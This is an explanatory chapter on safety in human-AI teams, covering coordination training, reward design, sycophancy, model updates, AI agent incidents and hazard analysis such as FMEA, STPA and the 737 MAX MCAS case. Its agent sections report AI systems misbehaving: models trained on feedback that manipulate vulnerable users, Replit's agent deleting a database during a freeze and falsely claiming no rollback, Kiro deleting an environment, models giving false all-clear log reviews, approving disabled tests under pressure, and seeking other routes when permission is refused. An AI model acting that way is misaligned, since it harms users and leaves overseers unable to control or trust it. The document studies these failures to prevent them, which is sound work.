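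Training in many environments does not fully solve the partner problem. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simple task in which two agents must meet at the same goal. Self-play across many environments still produced private conventions. With a new partner in a new environment, an agent trained this way scored about half as much as one also trained with varied partners. The better agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which required it to anticipate its partner.

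Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play one short Overcooked game with each of six agents. The agent trained with both kinds of variety scored highest, and people found it the most adaptive and the least frustrating. When paired with other agents, it also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to add the last one, but with a beginner, it completed a different pot itself.

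Other researchers have tried to make agents recognise a partner's strategy during the game. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort training partners into types, and the agent updates its estimate of the current partner's type after every move. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) reward an agent for steering the team towards patterns of play that have scored well before. They tested the agent with 30 people, 10 of whom each teamed up with a machine while the other 20 played in pairs with a machine as the third teammate. In a kitchen requiring a long chain of steps, single players averaged 251.4 points with the new agent and 217.0 and 173.7 with two others. Differences were statistically significant in only two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. People still trusted machine teammates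 less than human ones.

These studies make a good case that variety in training helps, but the evidence from human participants comes almost entirely from one cooking game and one card game. In both, a partner can often recover from a mismatch by watching and adjusting. Road users have less time to adjust and rely on conventions that self-play cannot reveal, such as which side of the road to use.

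In driving, a small amount of human data can supply some of these conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars with a simple reward: 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also penalized some policies for departing from a model of human driving. They tested the cars among recordings of real traffic. Cars trained only by self-play had at-fault collisions in 2.1% of tests, sometimes after driving through narrow gaps where a person would have waited. With 30 minutes of human driving data, the figure was 0.7%.

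However, the cars trained with human data left the road more often, in 1.4% of tests instead of 0.6%. As a result, the share of trips completed without either problem hardly changed (96.8% against 96.7%). The recorded drivers also could not react to the cars. Real drivers might have braked to avoid a collision or swerved in surprise at an unusual manoeuvre, so these rates do not show how the cars would do in live traffic.

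### Rewards that leave out the operator

A machine can train with a realistic partner and still learn to burden that partner if the reward ignores the person's effort, comfort or safety. Take the robot arm from the first section, which hands parts to a worker. If it earns 10 points for each part and loses 1 point for each second it spends moving, its reward over *n* parts and *t* seconds is

*R* = 10*n* − *t*

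Suppose a machine takes 4 seconds to carry a part to the worker's hand, but only 2 seconds if it stops halfway and makes the worker lean forward. Full delivery earns 6 points per part and stopping short earns 8. The highest-scoring policy therefore makes the worker lean for every part, perhaps hundreds of times a shift. The worker's effort keeps the number of parts high, so the problem doesn't show in the score.

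The designer could subtract *w* points for each lean. Stopping short would then earn 8 − *w*, so full delivery would earn more only if *w* were above 2. With *w* set to 1, the reward includes the worker's comfort, but the robot still stops short. Nobody knows the correct value of *w*, which depends on how much robot time should be given up to spare the worker's back.

Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem in Overcooked, where both players receive the same points no matter who does the work. When they trained agents with competent human models from the start, the agents in most kitchens let the human model earn the points and never learned to play well. The researchers fixed this by starting with self-play and introducing the human model gradually. Even so, in one starting position the finished agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

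In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that received measurements such as heart rate and breathing but whose reward had no term for the person's workload. Nineteen people used a NASA simulation in which they had to track a target, watch gauges and lights, manage fuel tanks and answer radio calls at once. The assistant could take over one task at a time. Its reward depended on how well the tasks went, with deductions when the person was idle and when the assistant automated a task.

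Each participant had one session with a rule-based assistant, which intervened when it estimated that the person was overloaded. In the other session, participants used an assistant trained beforehand on recorded data, which for some of them also kept learning during the session.

| | Rule-based | Trained beforehand | Still learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, as rated by participants (1 to 5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
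| Trust, as rated by participants (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Failure rate in watching gauges and lights | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Failure rate in answering radio calls | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Failure rate in managing fuel | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |

The assistant trained beforehand required the least effort, so leaving workload out of the reward did not necessarily burden people. But the version that kept learning required the most. Plausibly, when the reward omits effort, the result for the operator depends largely on chance. The experiment cannot confirm this, because no assistant had a workload term in its reward and only about half of the 19 people used each trained version.

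A reward can include the person directly. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, had a robot hand a mug to 12 people. The robot varied the mug's orientation, its distance from the person and the speed of approach. Its reward was the average of three scores between 0 and 1:

- mental comfort, estimated from how soon people began to move and how steadily they looked at the mug;
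- physical comfort, based on their most awkward posture during the handover;
- the robot's energy saving.

The robot learned settings that suited most participants, who also reported more comfort and trust. The researchers included the robot's energy in the reward partly because maximising physical comfort alone can produce long, unnatural movements that make people feel unsafe. The experiment shows that a reward with human terms can work, but it doesn't show how much harm those terms prevent, because the researchers did not test a reward without them.

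Both the measurements and the averaging have weaknesses. A nervous person who stares at an approaching robot might count as attentive and therefore comfortable. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as three scores of 0.7, so good results elsewhere can make up for one person's discomfort. That may be acceptable for comfort, but for safety a designer would usually want a fixed limit that no gain in speed or energy can offset.

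### Training on the user's approval

Designers often cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to judge answers. Developers of language models collect ratings or comparisons, train a second network to predict them, and train the model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The model can improve its score by being more useful or just more pleasing. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*.

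Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If quality has weight *w* in the reward and approval has the rest, the honest answer wins when

*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) > 0.4*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

which means *w* must be above 0.4. At a weight of 0.5, the honest answer leads by 0.75 to 0.65. At 0.3, the scores are reversed. A modest change in the mix can therefore switch which answer training favours.

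OpenAI described a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

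OpenAI had not caught the problem in its tests before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have backed up their impression. It released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. User approval was a poor check for sycophancy, because the same kind of approval had helped cause it.

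Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Testing with randomly sampled users could miss this fault, because the bad behaviour would appear in at most 2% of conversations on average.

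A later paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. It also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions rather than later behaviour, so the lasting harm is uncertain. But participants' preference for sycophantic answers suggests that training on more approval ratings of the same kind would make the problem worse.

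Users' ratings are still useful. In the Overcooked studies, they revealed frustrating behaviour that was not apparent from the scores. But a player can easily tell when a partner is blocking the way, whereas someone who asks for advice usually cannot tell whether it is good, especially when it is pleasant to hear. They may find out only after acting on it.

### Updates that break a working partnership

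People who use a machine for a while learn when to trust it. An update that makes the machine more accurate can still make the team perform worse, because what users learned applies to the old version.

Suppose an old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The user knows where it tends to fail and corrects 18 of its 20 errors, so the team gets 98 cases right. A new model is right on 85. It has fixed 13 of the old errors, but it fails on 8 cases that the old model always got right.

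| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model gets right | 80 | 85 |
| Familiar errors the user corrects | 18 | 5 |
| Familiar errors the user misses | 2 | 2 |
| New errors on cases the user trusts | 0 | 8 |
| Cases the team gets right | 98 | 90 |

The user does not check the 8 new errors, because the machine has been reliable on such cases in the past. The model now gets 5 more cases right, but the team gets 8 fewer right. If the new model had been right on 85 cases without making any new errors, the team would have got at least 98 right. The model is equally accurate after either update, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

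Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. If the old model got 80 cases right and the new model gets 72 of those right, the score is 90%. In an experiment with online workers, they showed that an update can make an AI adviser more accurate and still reduce the human-AI team's performance. They also retrained models for three high-stakes prediction tasks and found that ordinary methods did not produce compatible updates.

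Their remedy is to retrain the model with an extra penalty, added to the usual measure of error, for errors on cases that the old model got right. A larger penalty makes the new model more compatible but can reduce its accuracy, so the developer has to choose a balance. The right balance probably depends on the users, because new errors do more harm to someone who has worked with the old model for years than to someone who starts with the new one.

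Later researchers found the same problem in other kinds of model. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied image classifiers and called these new errors negative flips. They reduced these flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, especially on images the old model had classified correctly. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, used a small added component to reduce negative flips by up to 40% when replacing one language model with its successor. These results concern the models' answers and do not show how much better people work with the more compatible versions.

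Extra training for a particular situation can also damage abilities that someone relies on elsewhere. When Jha and colleagues trained their Overcooked agent further in a single kitchen, it worked better with new partners there but worse in kitchens it had not seen. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant that continued to learn had fewer failures in radio calls than the version trained beforehand, but more in watching gauges and lights. Different people used the two versions, so the experiment did not directly test a disrupted partnership. But an assistant that learns during use in effect updates itself constantly, so its operator has no release date to signal when to check its work more carefully.

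## How do AI agents built on language models harm the people who use them?

An AI agent built on a language model can edit files, run programs, send messages and spend money on its user's behalf. The user may not learn what it did until the files are gone or the money is spent. Whether this happens depends partly on the model and partly on what the people who set up the agent let it do without asking.

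### What the deployer chooses

Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to a program that treats some of the model's text as commands. The program gives the model the user's request, runs the command the model writes, and returns the result so the model can write the next command. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the program reaches its step limit.

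The *deployer* is whoever sets up the agent, which may be the company that sells it, an employer or the user. The deployer chooses the agent's permissions (which files, accounts and machines it can read or change) and its approval points (where it must wait for a person's consent). The deployer also decides whether people can undo the agent's actions, for example by restoring a backup that the agent cannot reach. Like the 2.5-degree limit in MCAS, these settings determine how much the machine can do before a person responds.

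Some products combine several of these choices in one control. Replit (2025), which sells a tool for building software from plain-language requests, introduced four levels of autonomy. The agent only works through a task list at the lowest level and does all the planning itself at the highest.

### Twelve ways to fail

In November 2026, Canwen Wang, Qing Xiao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sorted 695 incidents by what went wrong between the person and the agent. For their study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, they searched two public collections of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records, for 98 products they counted as agents, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. They found 979 records, removed 29 duplicates, and checked the other 950 against news reports. They then excluded 255 because the system was not an agent (135), it had caused no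 actual failure or harm (52), or the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it (68).

The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in total, or roughly a quarter of all eligible incidents. None of the 23 required a new category.

The researchers define agents broadly. In 453 of the incidents, the person took part in every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent worked more autonomously. The table shows the 12 failure modes in three stages, with an example of each from the more autonomous group. One incident can count under several modes.

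| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | Unclear role | 88 | 25 | A support agent called "Sam" told customers about a company policy that did not exist |
| | Unclear source of information | 224 | 40 | Amazon created shop listings from retailers' websites without their knowledge |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | An agent tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photos |
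| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | An agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31 |
| After an error | Undetected failure | 152 | 38 | An agent wrote a login check that worked backwards, and over 170 applications went live with the flaw |
| | No time to intervene | 60 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
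| | Failed intervention | 42 | 17 | An agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 | An agent clearing a cache deleted a whole drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin |
| Over time | Drift in behaviour | 56 | 13 | Customers talked a vending agent into giving goods away until the business went broke |
| | Overextended authority | 44 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro agent acted with an engineer's elevated access |
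| | Dependency | 54 | 5 | A driver held the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes on Tesla's Autopilot before a fatal crash |

All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy but take different forms. In one low-autonomy boundary violation, an Asian student asked an image tool for a more professional portrait, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could discard the picture, but the man who asked about eggs had already paid for them. An agent that could only report would have given him a list of prices. The researchers conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings.

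Restricting an agent's permissions limits the harm it can do almost by definition, since an agent that cannot spend money cannot buy unwanted eggs. It is less clear how much approval points help, because people may approve without reading. The researchers did not test either measure directly, but they recommend experiments that run the same model on the same task under different settings. They compared separate incidents from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so newer models and products may explain some of the differences.

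The counts do not show how often agents fail, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. Public records probably overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press, and underrepresent failures that companies caught internally. The two collections do not record how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether there was a point where a person had to approve its actions, or whether anyone could undo the result. Two researchers who coded the same 139 incidents mostly agreed, but their agreement does not correct mistakes in the news reports, and even the best-known cases contain disputed facts.

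### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. The agent then deleted the app's live production database, which, according to SaaStr, held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order in eleven warnings in capital letters.

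Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when its queries came back empty. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action without any record of why it took it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

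Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. NDTV quotes him promising a refund and an investigation. But the public evidence comes mainly from Lemkin. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback function.

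The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Unlike ATR on the MD-81, Replit's agent had received its operator's instruction, many times. But nothing enforced the freeze, and the agent still had permission to change the live data. Lemkin had not realised that development and production shared one database.

Replit began separating the development and production databases within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database can still reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags any change that could remove data, and the user has to approve it. The user therefore reviews these changes once, before they can do damage, instead of relying on the agent to obey a freeze.

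### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported this two months later, citing people familiar with the matter. According to The Standard's summary of that report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that, according to the Financial Times, AWS had at least two such outages, and its AI tools had an operator's permissions without a colleague having to review their work.

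Amazon blames user error, saying a misconfigured role gave too much access, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions and that no customers inquired about it. It calls the claim of a second outage "entirely false". In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

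The dispute continued after later outages in Amazon's business. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the staff meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

Both sides agree that Kiro had too much access at the time of the December outage, and Amazon is right that a person with that access could have caused the same outage. But the access only made the deletion possible. If the Financial Times is correct, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and an engineer making routine changes would probably have tried something less drastic first. It therefore seems reasonable to count both the access and Kiro's decision as causes.

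The press accounts also differ on whether AWS already required sign-off by two people. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies the case as one in which Kiro bypassed this normal requirement. According to The Decoder, no such review was mandatory for these tools at the time, and Amazon lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added afterwards. The difference affects the remedy, because AWS needed either to introduce the rule or, if it already existed, to stop agents from inheriting an engineer's way around it.

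### Harmless requests in a dangerous scene

An agent can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user asked. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested coding agents that see through a camera and write programs to move a robot arm. Some of the 36 simulated tasks involve malicious users, but many begin with a harmless request that the scene makes dangerous. In one, a user asks the robot to wipe a power strip, but the cloth is visibly wet. In another, a user asks it to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk.

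The researchers ran three OpenAI models in the company's Codex agent, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often the harmless requests ended in an unsafe state.

| Model | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, low effort | 71% |
| GPT-6-Astra, medium effort | 76% |
| GPT-6-Astra, high effort | 94% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 82% |

No agent refused a task or asked for confirmation, so in the remaining cases the agent tried to do the task but failed to reach the unsafe state. This may explain why more reasoning led to more unsafe outcomes, since a more skilful agent completes more of the tasks it attempts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 17 tasks, where one task changes a rate by about six points, so the smaller differences between models mean little.

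Sun and Zhang chose these tasks because they were hazardous, so the percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use, where most cloths are dry and most switches are safe to turn on. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a more cautious agent would interrupt safe tasks. An agent that asked for confirmation every time would get a perfect score, but users would soon stop reading the questions.

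The researchers also ran five tasks on a real robot arm, once each, and all five ended in the harmful outcome. In one, the agent rubbed a wet tissue over an exposed memory module clearly visible to its camera. In another, it spilled water on a module. The paper gives two descriptions of the request in that second task. One is to carry a cup across the workspace, and the other is to pour the liquid onto a circuit board, which would make the request itself harmful. The tissue task is therefore better evidence that the problem isn't limited to the simulator.

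Agents may also follow instructions that outsiders have planted in the emails, web pages or other material they read.

### Agents as teammates

Failing to notice a danger is also a problem when agents work in groups. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, with 25,960 scored runs. Each model first did a task alone with all the facts. In most tasks, it then worked in a small team with a cooperative teammate, and later with one that followed a script to cause trouble, such as pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact. Scores count only tasks that the model could solve alone, so a low score mostly reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of skill.

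Scores fell by 20 to 47 points when the teammate caused trouble. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still passed at least 93% of the tests of whether they would refuse unsafe shortcuts and report misconduct. They did worse when they had to notice a problem that nobody had pointed out. In one task, the model schedules operations. A colleague's list puts a patient with a latex allergy fourth, but the rules require that patient to go first. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list and had the patient moved, but GPT-6 Astra never opened it. In a closer study of six models, 88 of 91 failures to take the initiative happened because the model did not notice the need. Three of these models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet simulated workdays and 72% on busy ones.

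When one teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test, it agreed in 22% of runs. When at least four teammates backed the request, it agreed in 43 to 48%. With fifteen neutral teammates, it agreed in only 8%, so the pressure mattered more than the size of the team. Training on approval could plausibly strengthen this tendency to give in, but the study did not test that.

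In another test, models reviewed their teammates' logs, one of which was missing entries that would have revealed misconduct. With sixteen teammates, two Claude models gave a false all-clear in 74% of runs. They opened only some of the logs, did not report the deletion, and still made a claim about every log. A manager who relied on such a report would have no sign that the agent had skipped part of the work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time, so the failure is avoidable.

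The teammates in these tests were scripts and other language models. People might apply pressure less persistently or explain a problem more clearly, so the figures may not apply to teams that include people.

### Approvals, permissions and undoing

People are poor at reviewing a long series of requests, so making an agent ask before it acts does not reliably prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

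Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust. Refusing permission is not always effective, because agents then look for another way to reach the goal.

Even a careful user may lack the information needed to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this information may lie outside the action itself. For example, an agent might ask to read a customer list and, an hour later, to email a file to a supplier. Each request looks reasonable, and neither prompt shows that the file contains the list.

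Narrower permissions can limit harm without relying on the user's attention. A common method is a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where the agent may act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. This figure measures interruptions, not harm, and a sandbox protects only what its designers correctly placed outside it. The agent that deleted a database in nine seconds used an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete live data. Some practitioners also found that agents stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

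If an agent attempts a destructive command in one task out of 1,000, and the command would destroy 500 hours of work, the expected loss is half an hour per task. If the agent asks for approval 20 times per task and the user spends ten seconds on each prompt, reviewing takes 200 seconds. A user who catches 60% of the destructive commands saves 18 minutes per task on average, so the prompts are well worth the time. Making actions reversible limits the damage when approval prompts and other measures fail.

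Suppose an hourly backup reduces the loss to two hours, one of lost work and one spent restoring the rest. The expected loss falls to about 7 seconds per task, so the same approval prompts save about 4 seconds but still take 200 seconds. Where a reliable backup exists, most approvals are probably a waste of attention. But the backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, which wasn't the case in the nine-second deletion.

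Some agent actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, leaking a customer record or burning a desk. Requiring approval only for such actions makes sense, so that users see few enough prompts to read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Some coding agents now use automated review to decide which actions to allow. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which such systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's request was ambiguous.

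These measures are weakest against dangers like wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. The robot needs permission to wipe things, and nobody can undo a short circuit. A prompt that asked whether to wipe the power strip would only repeat the user's request. For the prompt to be useful, the agent would have to mention that the cloth is wet, which it can do only if it has noticed.

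## How are these hazards found on paper?

An engineer who thinks through a robot's tasks in advance might foresee a danger that the robot would not detect, such as a wet cloth. *Hazard analysis* is the search for such dangers in a machine's plans, often before the machine is built. Functional hazard assessment starts from what the machine is meant to do, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from its parts, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the commands that people and software give.

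### Rating failures by severity

In aviation, a functional hazard assessment goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers list the functions, such as moving the stabilizer when the pilot presses a switch.
2. For each function, they describe how it could go wrong. It might stop working, act when it should not, or act by the wrong amount.
3. They judge the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers, sometimes with pilots in a simulator.
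4. They rate the severity of that effect.
5. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how closely they must study its causes.

The table shows the ratings with the probability limits usual in aviation.

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
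| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly some deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in 1 billion |

For the top two ratings, engineers must also do an FMEA and draw a *fault tree*, which starts from the bad event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers add the probabilities of two rare failures if either is enough to cause the event, and multiply them if both must happen and they are independent. For example, two independent sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

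This approach concentrates effort on the worst dangers, but every later step depends on a rating that engineers may choose early, when they know little about how the finished machine will behave.

### Going through the parts

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the machine's parts, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail, why, and with what effect. *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scoring. The team rates each failure for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ratings and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

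MammoBot, a prototype from the University of York, can serve as an example. Its two robot arms support patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients themselves because of the radiation. Heat-sensing cameras track the patient's posture, and a sensor in each robot wrist measures force. An invented line for one of these sensors, with ratings from 1 to 10, might look like this:

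| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right wrist force sensor | Reads too low | Arm presses too hard on the patient | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

The product can be misleading. A screen that often freezes for a few seconds might score 3 for severity, 6 for frequency and 5 for detection, and its product of 90 would rank it above the sensor that could injure someone. A sensible team would therefore review every high-severity line, whatever its product.

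FMEA can also miss hazards that arise when every part works. Suppose the cameras locate the patient correctly, but the patient then shifts in the chair and the arm moves to where the patient used to be. The cameras, software and motors have all done what their designers intended, so a team that asks only how each part could fail has nowhere to record this hazard.

### How the assessment of MCAS went wrong

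MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down on a false reading from one vane, went through a functional hazard assessment in late 2012. According to KNKT, Boeing's pilots used a simulator to assess two hazards: an unintended activation up to its limit, which was then 0.6 degrees, and an unwanted stabilizer movement equivalent to three seconds of runaway trim. Boeing rated both as "major" in normal flight, so it did not have to do an FMEA or draw a fault tree for unintended activation.

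The engineers created the failure in the simulator by moving the stabilizer as fast as MCAS would. They did not simulate a false vane reading, which would also have shaken the control column and made the instruments disagree. The test pilots therefore had a simpler task than the Lion Air pilots, who faced several confusing problems at once.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, hold the nose up with the column, trim away the force, and use the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued. KNKT gives the assumed response time as three seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, gives it as four seconds, with one to recognise the problem and three to react.

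In four seconds, MCAS moves the stabilizer by about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot can easily overcome. But the Lion Air captain took ten seconds to use the trim switch, which at low speed was long enough for the final version of MCAS to reach its full limit.

The panel found no studies to support the official figures. The three-second assumption dates from decades ago, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. The guidance is also meant for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer than the official times, even when they expected the event.

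When Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, it kept the rating, reasoning that high speed was still the critical case and that the limit there had hardly changed. KNKT's report contradicts itself on whether pilots tried the new limit in the simulator. One passage describes a simulator evaluation that rated the low-speed hazard as minor, while another states that Boeing simulated only the 0.6 degrees.

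Boeing never tested repeated activation in the simulator and instead assumed that pilots would rebalance the aircraft each time. The limit on how far each activation can move the stabilizer hardly matters if they do, but two uncorrected activations could move it 5 degrees under the new limit, compared with 1.2 under the old one.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the system safety assessment for MCAS stopped at Revision C of the requirements, which contained only the values for high speed. Revision D added the values for low speed, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. The panel found no documented analysis of MCAS risks or failures after Revision C.

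Boeing's separate analysis of vane failures covered only the worst case, in which one vane stops working and the other gives a false reading. Because Boeing already counted this combination as catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore never examined what MCAS would do in the milder but much more likely case of one false reading and one good one, which occurred on both accident flights.

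A catastrophic rating would probably have kept Boeing from relying on a single vane. Boeing's count of stall warnings around take-off comes to about one in 10 million flight hours. This is only a rough guide to how often a vane could give MCAS a false reading, since some of the warnings were genuine and the count leaves out the rest of the flight. A failure at that rate is about 100 times rarer than the limit for a major hazard, but about 100 times too common for a catastrophic one.

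The assessment was also circular. Boeing rated the hazard as major because it assumed pilots would respond quickly, and that rating exempted it from the analyses most likely to challenge the assumption. KNKT argues that an FMEA could have identified the single vane as a weak point.

The panel also questioned a calculation for rarer conditions outside normal flight, where unintended activation counted as "hazardous" and its probability had to be below 1 in 10 million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in such conditions, so the probability of a system failure only had to be below 1 in 10,000. The panel thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant to help choose flight tests and should not count towards this limit.

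The panel's broadest finding was that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The analysis was scattered over several documents, and Boeing had reused parts of it from the previous 737 without enough checking. The rules for modified aircraft made this easier, because they require an assessment only of what the manufacturer changes and what the change affects. Boeing had not changed the vanes, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not cover the vanes' effect on MCAS. The panel recommended that the rules also cover the effects of unchanged parts on changed ones.

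It also had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a finished design, when the assessments should have shaped the design. For MCAS, Boeing relied on the pilot first, although its own instructions ranked that below removing a hazard or adding protective features and warnings.

### Asking about commands

An analyst using STPA does not need to find a broken part. The method has four steps, which MammoBot can illustrate.

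The analyst begins by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For MammoBot, the losses would include an injury, needless radiation and a missed cancer. The hazards include an arm that presses too hard and an arm that withdraws its support while the patient still depends on it.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they get. The radiographer commands the robot and the X-ray machine, and the robot's software commands the arms. The cameras, force sensors and display carry information back. The patient is also a controller, because they can stop the robot by saying "stop".

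The analyst then asks whether every command is dangerous in four cases: if it is missing; if it is given; if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; and if it lasts too long or ends too soon. Any combination of command and context that leads to a hazard is an *unsafe control action*. The table applies these questions to the X-ray exposure.

| Problem with the command | Example | Possible result |
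|---|---|---|
| Missing | The radiographer does not trigger the X-ray | The patient has to hold the position longer |
| Present but unsafe | The radiographer uses the wrong settings | A poor image or too much radiation |
| Wrong time | The radiographer triggers it before the patient is still | A blurred image and a second dose |
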